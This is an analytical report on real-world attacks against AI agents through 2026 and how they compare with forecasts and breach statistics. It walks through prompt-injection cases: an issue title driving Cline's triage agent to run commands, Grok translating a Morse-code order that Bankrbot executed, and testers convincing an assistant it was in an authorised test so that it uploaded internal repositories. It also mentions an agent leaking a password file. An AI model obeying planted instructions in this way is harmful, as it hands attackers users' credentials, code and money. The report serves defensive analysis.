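Agents read many things that never appear in a public web archive. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that bar crawlers, including most social media, which Google left for a separate study. It also excludes private email, shared documents and internal messages. A scan of Common Crawl would not have found the email used in the EchoLeak demonstration or the false error report used in agentjacking. Zenity Labs' *Security Research from the AI Agent Frontier* lists research on attacks that its staff observed on Moltbook, a live network of agents. Scans of ordinary websites may miss these attacks too.

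Attackers can also hide planted text on public pages by showing it only to visitors that behave like AI agents. Everyone else, including a crawler, sees a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they searched text for known phrases, which could miss instructions in images, in other languages or in unusual wording. A search for instructions would also miss Choi and colleagues' fake "Read more" button, because it contains none.

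Other problems make the threat look larger than it is. Researchers and hobbyists put up test pages, and a scan can't always distinguish these from attacks. Some websites also repeat a single instruction many times. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,262 instructions from one site, all telling an AI to send its user to a particular address.

Security companies also report some of the same pages. The $5,000 request appears in both Sewani's list and Unit 42's, and the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Adding the lists together would count these cases twice.

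The mix of aims depends on where a team looks and how it classifies what it finds. Unit 42 found that data destruction was the aim in 14.2 percent of cases, but it did not publish the total number of cases, and it used data collected by its own systems, not a broad sample of the web. Khodayari and colleagues found that destructive and similar commands made up only about 1 percent of the instructions they collected.

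Even an accurate count of hostile pages would not show how often they work. Planted text shows that someone wanted to influence an AI system, but researchers would need records from the agent's owner or the attacker to find out whether any system followed the instructions.

### Tools for sale

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The report draws on research that the security company Proofpoint published in July. Criminals have begun to offer each other services for these attacks, some from about $150 a month. If one in 6.5 agents paid $3, as in Zscaler's test, a scammer would recover that fee after reaching about 325 agents able to pay.

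A tool offered for sale is better evidence of criminal interest than a joke on someone's blog, because the seller expects buyers. But an advertisement doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it.

The security company Bitsight followed posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67 percent. Bitsight counted the three subjects together, so the increase includes discussion of agents that criminals run themselves. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Buyers use it to attack ordinary systems, and the owners of the keys pay for the computing.

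On the same forums, mentions of phishing fell by 8.5 percent and mentions of ransomware by 49 percent. Part of the fall in ransomware talk probably reflects police takedowns and moves to closed channels, and criminals may also say little about a method that everyone already knows. The declines therefore don't necessarily mean that criminals are shifting away from attacks on people. The most popular AI topic was still jailbreaking, which criminals use to make a model help them.

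Some forum members were studying FakeGit, a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories. More than 800 of these posed as skills or MCP servers for AI agents, and Help Net Security reports that the attackers wanted public directories of AI tools to list them. In this supply-chain attack, a developer who connected one of the fake tools to an agent could install malware without anyone having to deceive the model.

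### Stolen keys and configuration files

Password thieves have started to look for the settings files of AI development tools. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* attributes this finding to Google's threat analysts. A settings file can show which systems an agent connects to, and it sometimes contains the keys to them.

Developers often store keys this way because the instructions for their tools recommend it. TrendAI examined the source code of more than 19,000 MCP servers. According to Moneycab's *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld*, 48 percent of the projects advised users to keep credentials in unprotected files.

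Google's analysts also found more buyers and sellers of AI accounts during 2026, and Biometric Update reports that the average advertised price per account more than doubled. This is early support for TrendAI's forecast that criminals will value compromised systems by the AI access they offer. But the price doesn't show whether buyers wanted the owner's agents and files or, as in LLMjacking, only free use of the models.

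Attackers' own agents are adding to the supply of stolen credentials. On one exposed server, Google found an automated system holding more than 23,800 keys and other secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Its operators were using AI to collect keys to other people's AI services, so neither "attack using AI" nor "attack on an agent" fully describes the case.

### Exposed gateways

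Other attackers look for keys on the servers that connect companies' software to AI models. TrendAI counted more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways, one type of these servers, that outsiders could reach over the internet. The count doesn't show how many had weak security or had been broken into.

Amazon's decoy servers have recorded attackers searching for such gateways. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes the activity recorded from 3 October to mid-November 2026. The attackers' AI agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, tested them and saved the ones that worked. They preferred gateways because a single gateway can hold keys for several AI providers.

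The attacking agents revealed their instructions and reported findings to the decoys, which gave Amazon an unusually detailed view of the campaign. Amazon could not verify every result in those records, but it had moderate confidence that the attackers were using ARTEX, the free framework the FBI had warned about.

Columbus Post reports that the attackers tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and known software flaws. None of these methods required planting instructions for a victim's agent. A company could block most of these attempts with ordinary security measures, although Voice&Data reports that attackers or researchers found a way around one official fix for an AI gateway.

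TrendAI also found 1,467 exposed MCP servers in its study of the first half of 2026. According to Moneycab, outsiders could reach a function for running database commands on 70 host machines, and at least three servers gave access to patient data without a login. Someone who found one of those three could read the records without hijacking an agent.

TrendAI concluded that AI security incidents in that period more often involved missing logins, unpatched software, carelessly stored keys and misplaced trust than attacks on the models themselves, which were rare. More than 70 percent of the exploits that criminal buyers sought were for flaws over two years old.

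## Cases in which agents were compromised

At least eight times between July 2025 and September 2026, outside attackers reached agents that people were using for real work, or the software around those agents. Some exploited the model's judgement, while others exploited an add-on, a dependency (other software that a program needs to run) or an ordinary software flaw, or used a stolen credential.

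### Cline's bug-report agent

In early 2026, someone broke into the automated system that Cline used to build and publish new versions of its open-source coding agent, which had passed five million installs.

The attacker probably got in through another agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline began using Claude to sort the bug reports that users file on GitHub. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Instructions in a report's title could therefore make it run an attacker's code.

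The agent could read the project's code but not change it, and it could write only to bug reports. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that built Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly process, which had the tokens for publishing Cline, would then load them. A review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this route to the tokens.

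The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January. Khan's *Clinejection* lists several more attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive, none of which got a useful answer. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry developers use to install JavaScript packages.

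On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline replaced the altered version about eight hours later, after roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines (grith.ai)* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no theft of user data. The confirmed harm is unwanted software on some developers' machines and the loss of the token.

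The evidence for prompt injection is circumstantial. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, and on 10 February received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials. Khan calls the bug-report agent the most obvious entry point but is not certain that the attacker used it. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite. It reports that a bug hunter found Khan's test attack before Khan published it, and then used it against Cline.

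The attack could have worked. When Khan tried it on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions every time, though the same model had been the hardest to hijack in Gray Swan's public contest. Cline's design may explain part of the difference. The workflow pasted each report's title into the instructions it gave Claude, so the attacker's words were mixed with the developer's. They did not arrive in a tool result, where models learn to follow instructions less readily.

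### Grok and a message in Morse code

In May 2026 an attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet associated with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The theft involved Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's wallet first gained wider transfer privileges in Bankrbot's system, apparently through an NFT, a unique digital token. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order.

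Bankrbot sent out 3 billion DRB tokens, which the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker used the wallet's permissions and did not need its private key. According to *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*, most of the money was reportedly returned.

The mistake that allowed the theft was letting Bankrbot treat whatever Grok posted as instructions from the wallet's owner. Decoding Morse code could not have lost any money on its own. A cap on transfers, or a person's approval for large ones, would have stopped the theft even after Grok translated the message. The exchange took place in public posts, which helped outsiders reconstruct it, but the attacker's original message has since disappeared and CryptoSlate could not review it.

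### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, to target the developers who used it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, traces the break-in to a GitHub token with more access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release system automatically included that code in the next version.

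The added code was meant to start the Amazon Q agent on the developer's computer and give it a prompt. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the prompt was an instruction to run commands that would wipe the computer and the developer's cloud resources. The agent would have acted with the developer's permissions. But the attacker made a syntax error, so the code never ran, and AWS reports no damage to customers.

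Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the tampering to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. AWS then replaced the token, removed the code and published a clean version. The attacker did not need to fool a model to get in. As in the Nx attack a month later, the prompt was a payload inside malicious software that could have deleted files without a prompt.

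### Add-ons for OpenClaw

Criminals had already targeted OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed. It is an open-source personal assistant whose users can add skills from a public directory called ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes skills that appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026, posing as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

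Most of the deception was aimed at people. The skills came with convincing instructions to download and install another program, which stole passwords. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, also describes a campaign that tricked users into downloading malware. In these cases, victims visited the directory because of the agent, and the malware ran with the victims' own permissions.

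Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill can also contain plain-language instructions for the agent, which then uses its access to files, command lines and stored passwords on the attacker's behalf. Because OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent's permissions, the skill could act through any account the agent was logged in to.

Researchers from several security companies found the skills by scanning the directory. ClawHub took many down, though VPN Central reports that others stayed online with thousands of downloads. None of these companies has published the number of victims or their total losses.

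### LiteLLM and the theft from Mercor

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an AI gateway program. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, for about 40 minutes before it quarantined them. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers.

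The attackers wanted the keys on machines that ran or built AI software, and those keys carried their owners' permissions. The attack did not require any agent to act. Companies that used LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it specified the exact version of every component and so never fetched the new versions.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, the security scanner it ran on its own code. Integrity360, a security company, traces the attack back to hackerbot-claw, the AI-run account that stole an access token from Trivy in February. According to Integrity360, a criminal group called TeamPCP used leftover access in March to distribute a tampered version of the scanner, which then stole LiteLLM's publishing token.

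The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models. It confirmed a security incident and, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. The extortion group Lapsus$ released a sample of what it claimed was Mercor's data, including internal messages. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ obtained the data if TeamPCP carried out the attack. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

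TeamPCP used prompt injection elsewhere. Mandiant, which responded to many incidents linked to the group, lists more than half a dozen methods TeamPCP used against AI tools and open-source software. One was planting instructions to manipulate AI coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. Mandiant does not report how often this worked or what victims lost when it did.

### A hijacked coding session

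Mandiant also investigated an intrusion at an unnamed software company. The attacker took control of a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Once installed on the developer's machine, the package stole GitHub access tokens.

The attacker then used the developer's session to release Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads between code repositories. It reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories, collecting secrets and copying source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee's machine.

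This case most closely matches what Bugcrowd's Dave Gerry expects, an attack inside a company through an agent that employees trust. The developer had good reason to accept the recommendation, since coding assistants routinely suggest packages. But Mandiant does not explain how the attacker gained control of the session. The intrusion may have begun when the model wrongly followed planted text, or the attacker may already have had access to the workstation and used the assistant as a convincing way to spread the intrusion.

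### Meta's account recovery assistant

The case with the most confirmed victims involved an AI support assistant that Meta had introduced in March 2026 and that could help people recover Instagram accounts. Attackers asked the assistant to link their email address to someone else's account, then used that address to reset the password.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for the trick spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May. Over that weekend attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images. SecurityWeek also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim and reports that criminals sold some of the accounts.

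The assistant used Meta's authority over accounts, and the users suffered the losses. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected. According to Security Boulevard (2026), the attackers could take over only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Meta did not know what the attackers had read or copied.

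The Decoder reports that Meta switched off the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated reset links and forced affected users to change their passwords. It is less clear when the attack ended. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, a Meta spokesperson called the problem fixed on a Monday, but more users reported losing their accounts on the Tuesday.

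*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes Meta's lawyer as saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug was to blame. Much of the coverage instead describes a gullible chatbot. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but the attack method supports its explanation. The attackers made a plain request for a service the assistant offered, without hiding anything or overriding any instructions. No other software checked whether the email address belonged to the account's owner. An ordinary web form without that check would have failed in the same way.

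### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, exploited a flaw in it to get into target networks. The report is based on a March 2026 analysis by Ctrl-Alt-Intel, which studies such groups. An intruder who exploits the flaw also gets the access tokens and keys stored in the workspace, and can use them to enter the services the agents connect to.

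The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* has since warned of another flaw, which lets an outsider run code on a default installation without logging in. A software update fixed that flaw. The targets have not been named, so their losses are unknown.

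### How many attacks needed prompt injection

| Case | What the attacker exploited | Prompt injection needed? | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | The model's judgement, then a shared cache | Probably | A publishing token; unwanted software on users' machines |
| Grok and Bankrbot | The model's judgement, and one agent's trust in another | Yes, in published accounts | $150,000 to $200,000 in tokens, mostly returned |
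| Amazon Q | An over-privileged token, then the extension | Not to get in | None |
| OpenClaw | Add-ons | Not in the main campaign | No published total |
| LiteLLM | A dependency | No | Data from Mercor; other victims mostly unknown |
| Unnamed software company | A coding session and a poisoned package | Unknown | Source code and secrets |
| Meta | A missing check in ordinary software | No | Up to 20,225 accounts |
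| Langflow | A software flaw | No | Unknown |

Only two of these eight attacks seem to have depended on prompt injection, which several forecasters, including Google and Palo Alto Networks, emphasise as the way into a company's agents. The evidence for both is incomplete. Three attacks did not need prompt injection at all, and the Amazon Q attacker and the main OpenClaw campaign got in without it.

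The proportion is a poor estimate for attacks in general because investigators are likely to find a larger share of the package attacks. Anyone can download a tampered package and examine it years later, whereas a planted instruction may survive only in the logs of the agent that read it. Even so, most of the confirmed harm to date has come through routes that a perfectly obedient model would not close.

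Broad permissions also mattered where a model's judgement did fail. Cline let strangers start an agent that could run any command, whereas the code reviewer that hackerbot-claw tried to deceive could only read and comment. Rizwan compares this to "giving every GitHub user shell access", and Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will have no command-line access.

### Has one agent hijacked another?

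As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker's agent broke into an organisation by hijacking a victim's agent. Hackerbot-claw tried this and failed. It also stole a token from Trivy, which may have led to the LiteLLM attack, but it did so through a badly configured workflow rather than by hijacking an agent, and TeamPCP carried out the later stages.

In the Grok case, one agent's output took control of another, but a person wrote the original message, and the target was a wallet rather than a company's systems. The newsletter title about Cline, which described an agent compromised by an agent to deploy an agent, is accurate in a narrow sense. Claude was probably the way in and OpenClaw was the payload, but the attacker, as far as anyone knows, was a person.

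LMG Security (2026) describes how one agent might have reached another by accident. An agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project, but the attack failed because the person who opened the malicious code didn't have permission to add it to the project. LMG argues that all the conditions for success would have been met if a maintainer had investigated on their own laptop while logged in and using an AI assistant. This scenario is plausible, but it did not happen.

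### Why cases go unreported

Companies often learn of these attacks from someone else. Meta discovered its flaw on 31 May, the day the instructions spread on Telegram, but dated the breach to 17 April, so attackers may have been using the assistant for more than six weeks. Khan warned Cline for 39 days before it acted. In the Amazon case, BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

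Agents also do risky things during ordinary work, which makes a hijacking hard to notice. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that sent a file of company passwords to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. No attacker was involved. The engineer had asked for a code review, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to a token in that file. A company that misses this for three weeks would probably also miss an attacker who got the assistant to open the same file.

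Even a company that knows about an attack can have trouble establishing what happened. Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, after checking a management page that showed no active ones. The page did not display the exposed token, and Cline learned of its mistake only after someone used that token.

US state data breach laws require companies to disclose the loss of personal information, but generally not the loss of source code or access tokens. Meta's case is public in unusual detail because the accounts contained personal information. Besides the total it gave Maine, the company had to write to other states, and Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) reports 37 affected users to Nebraska's attorney general. Mandiant's client lost both source code and access tokens, and it has not been publicly named.

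Victims of the LiteLLM attack have been slow to come forward. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, described Mercor as the first confirmed victim to disclose a breach, about a week after the malicious versions appeared. Halborn, another security company, suggests that some other victims may not have realised that the attackers had their credentials. If so, a later intrusion using those credentials might be recorded as an ordinary stolen login.

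Companies can also make a disclosed incident sound smaller than it was. In its first bulletin on Amazon Q, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a code change and that the issue had not affected end users. The revised bulletin acknowledged that the malicious code had shipped with the extension and had failed only because of the syntax error. McLaughlin criticised AWS's slow disclosure in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

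### Why other cases look larger than they were

Security firms have the opposite incentive, to make attacks sound worse. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* describes the Cline attack next to an advertisement for grith's own product, which protects coding agents. The 4,000 figure counts downloads, and one machine can download a package several times. The headline also suggests something worse than the installation of OpenClaw, a legitimate program. But grith has a point about the danger, because OpenClaw has wide access to any computer it runs on and the developers had not agreed to install it.

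Counts of malicious OpenClaw skills differ by a factor of five:

- ThaiCERT reported more than 230.
- Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, gives the security firm Koi's count of 341, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign.
- Kaspersky counts more than 600, according to CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается*, a Russian report on its annual review.
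- VPN Central gives 1,184, from 12 accounts, one of which published 677.

The counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions. They all measure how much the attackers uploaded. A single criminal with a script can publish hundreds of skills in a few days, so even the highest count is compatible with few attackers and few victims.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines (automated processes for building and testing code). The entry refers to exposed credentials and a risk of data breaches. An organisation that replaced its credentials in time may have lost nothing, so the 2,500 figure is closer to a count of organisations at risk than a count of completed thefts.

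Other lists mix attacks with research. Akto, which sells security for AI agents, includes a flaw called BodySnatcher in a collection of AI attacks. A researcher found the flaw in software from ServiceNow, whose products automate office work, and Akto describes no criminal use of it. The four teams that "broke AI agents" in the headline of Constantin's July article were also researchers, but a reader who saw only the headline could count four break-ins.

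Kaspersky's review also lists the Hugging Face break-in among the year's attacks on AI services, along with LiteLLM, OpenClaw and Langflow, although no outside attacker was behind it.

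## What breach records and surveys show, and how the forecasts have fared

Known cases can't show what share of break-ins involve agents, because that also requires a count of all the other break-ins. Three large annual reports cover breaches of every kind, and their 2026 editions mostly describe events in 2025.

### The leading ways in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and forensic firms. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations in 2025. Verizon's ranking of how attackers got in leaves out breaches caused by errors or by misuse of legitimate access, while Mandiant's includes malicious insiders.

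| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |

The rest of Mandiant's cases began with access that another attacker had already gained (10 percent), a compromised website or malicious advertisement (8 percent), an insider (6 percent), a third party (5 percent) or some other route (13 percent).

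Software flaws lead both rankings. In Verizon's data, their share rose from 20 to 31 percent in a year. Over the same period, the number of flaws the median organisation had to fix that attackers were known to exploit rose from 11 to 16, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days.

eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a different leader. Phishing was still the most common way in among the 602 breached organisations that IBM studied, a much smaller sample than Verizon's.

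Neither Verizon's list of leading routes nor Mandiant's has an entry for AI agents.

### Where an attack on an agent would appear

Verizon classifies incidents with a standard vocabulary called VERIS, which defines a social attack as one that exploits people. Its definition of a person includes the note "No AI chatbots allowed." An email that deceives only an employee's AI assistant therefore doesn't count as a social attack.

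Mandiant's definition of an exploit also leaves out many hijackings, because it requires a software flaw with a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A flaw in a particular product can have an identifier, but the general tendency of language models to follow planted text does not.

The table applies each company's definitions to typical attacks.

| Attack | Likely label at Verizon | Likely label at Mandiant |
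|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant send out files | Hacking, outside the four routes above | Other, unless the flaw has a CVE identifier |
| A thief logs in with an agent's key | Credential abuse | Stolen credentials |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in the agent's platform | Exploitation of a vulnerability | Exploit |
| A caller tricks the help desk, then uses an employee's assistant | Pretexting (live deception) | Voice phishing |

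Some attacks on agents would not count as breaches. Verizon uses that word only for confirmed disclosure of data, so a scam that gets a shopping agent to pay $3 would be an incident at most.

Most hijackings by planted text would fall into Mandiant's "other" group, so their share is at most about 13 percent. The true share must be well below that, because the group also includes supply-chain compromises, password guessing and several other methods. Stolen agent keys, which would be counted in the 9 percent for stolen credentials, could add to the total.

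Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But its investigators saw attackers steal credentials for AI applications. They also investigated malware that started AI assistants on victims' machines and used them to search for configuration files, the method used in the Nx attack.

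This year Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in, which reduced the share for credential abuse to 13 percent, from the 16 percent it would have had under the old list. If Verizon adds agents in a future edition, some breaches will move out of the older categories, and the first figure for agents could look like a surge in attacks even if only the labels had changed.

### IBM's count of attacks on AI systems

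IBM (2026) found that more than 20 percent of the 602 organisations it studied reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026.

IBM studies only organisations that have suffered a breach, so among all companies, attackers breached the AI systems of fewer than one in five. "Models or applications" is also a wider category than agents, and could include a chatbot without tools or a model from which someone extracted the training data.

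The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27 percent each. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92 percent of the organisations with such a breach lacked proper access controls for AI. These findings fit the known cases, in which attackers often got in through missing checks, stolen tokens and tampered add-ons.

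Prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of incident, costing $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 120 of the 602 organisations reported any breach of an AI system, and the average for prompt injection is based on only some of those, so a few very costly cases could have raised it.

IBM also found that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", a 56 percent increase in a year. That share matches Gartner's forecast for 2028, but the two measure different things, because in most of these attacks AI was the attackers' tool, used for deepfake impersonation or to make malware.

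### What security staff have experienced

Surveys can pick up incidents that never reach an outside investigator. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that one in eight reported AI breaches was linked to agents. Even if every respondent had reported one breach, that would be only about 31 cases. "Linked to" could include an agent that leaked data by mistake.

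The most frequently cited source of AI breaches in the survey, at 35 percent, was a supply-chain attack in which malware is hidden in public collections of models and code.

Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners by the security testing company Cobalt. About one in five organisations had confirmed an AI-related incident. The leading cause, behind 44 percent of confirmed incidents, was "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools their company has not approved. Prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain problems all ranked lower. A shadow AI incident need not involve an attack on an agent, as when an employee pastes confidential code into an unapproved chatbot. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11 percent of organisations had an incident with a cause other than shadow AI.

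In HiddenLayer's survey, 31 percent of respondents did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the previous 12 months, and more than half admitted that they had withheld a breach report for fear of the reaction. Both answers suggest that surveys miss cases, although the broad wording of "AI breach" pushes the totals up.

According to Cobalt's records of its own tests, about one in three flaws found in AI systems was high risk, compared with about one in eight in other systems. Companies had fixed only 38 percent of the serious AI flaws, the lowest rate for any kind of system Cobalt tests. Attackers could exploit the unfixed flaws, but the records don't show how often they have.

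In a follow-up study in May 2026, IBM found that 85 percent of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. In the original study, only 64 percent had planned to spend more after suffering a breach. Surveys of what people fear will therefore give higher numbers than surveys of what has happened to them. The fear in this case was mainly of attackers' AI.

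### Mandiant's real cases and its test attacks

Mandiant's review of AI risk, published in September 2026, is more recent than the breach reports. It covers real intrusions and attacks that Mandiant's staff carried out on clients' systems with permission. Prompt injection is much more prominent in the authorized attacks.

In the tests, prompt injection was a primary way to attack companies' AI systems, along with wrong file permissions and weak access controls. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes one target, an internal assistant that managed a company's code and automated builds. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled.

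The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' GitHub account. The company's controls didn't block the upload because they allowed connections to all of GitHub. A rule that allowed only the company's own repositories might have stopped the theft even after the testers had fooled the model.

The real intrusions include the hijacked coding session and TeamPCP's attacks, which used prompt injection among other methods. In other cases in the review, the attackers used AI. At a healthcare organisation, for example, an intruder with a stolen developer credential used AI to debug during the break-in. In May, Google disclosed that a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use the exploit against many targets.

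Much of the difference probably arises because testers look for prompt injection, which clients want to know about, whereas criminals can choose any method. Investigators may also miss some real injections.

In several other tests, the testers got access by an old method, deceiving a person, and then used the company's own approved AI to steal data and change security policies. Jurgen Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, described these tests in April in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (2026).

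Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security expected criminals to use this sequence. A ranking by first point of entry would count it as phishing, so agents could play a part in many breaches without ever being listed as a way in. A survey on "AI incidents" could make the opposite error by including events that involved no attacker. In one such case from Mandiant's review, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

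### The rise in attacks using AI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (24 November), the FBI (5 December) and Japan's privacy regulator (during the autumn) all reported a rise in attacks that use AI. This rise is not evidence that attackers have switched from targeting people to targeting AI agents. In a case the FBI reported in November, the attacker used an AI framework called ARTEX to get from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to IT-Online.

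Attackers who use AI still aim much of it at people and ordinary software. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the break-in techniques these users sought help with, 44 percent involved phishing and 32 percent involved software flaws. Yet phishing's share of the breaches Verizon recorded barely changed, which suggests that AI had not made phishing much more successful against organisations.

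Most of the users wanted help with familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques Verizon examined were rare, meaning that at most one known piece of malware or hacking tool already used each one. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes evidence of entirely new attack types as "limited rather than absent", and says that this evidence may grow as AI improves.

More attacks using AI would also make it harder for agents to reach a given share of breaches, because other breaches would increase too. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 breaches come through agents. If the number coming through agents doubles to 50 while all other breaches rise by half, the agents' share increases only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

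### Did the forecasts for 2026 come true?

Google expected a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems in 2026, and it was probably right about the rise. The share of organisations reporting breaches of AI models or applications was 13 percent in IBM (2025) and more than 20 percent in the 2026 study. In a random sample of 602, a figure of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

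However, only the last two months of IBM's newer period fall in 2026, and the evidence for the rest of the year is less systematic. Most of the publicly known compromises of agents date from 2026, and criminals discussed agents and prompt injection more often on the forums Bitsight monitors. Both increases could partly reflect greater attention to the subject.

The evidence that attacks are "targeted" is weaker. The malicious OpenClaw skills and the tampered LiteLLM package hit whoever installed them, and the attackers on Amazon's decoy servers were looking for any exposed AI gateway. Few of the known cases involve prompt injection, which Google emphasized.

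Palo Alto Networks predicted that in 2026 attackers would switch from humans to agents as their primary target. The prediction has almost certainly failed. Voice and email phishing together started 17 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and phishing and pretexting started up to 22 percent of the breaches Verizon analyzed. For the prediction to hold, attacks on agents would have had to grow within a year from a share too small for either company to list to more than 17 percent. Mandiant's September review and the official accounts from the autumn show no sign of such a change.

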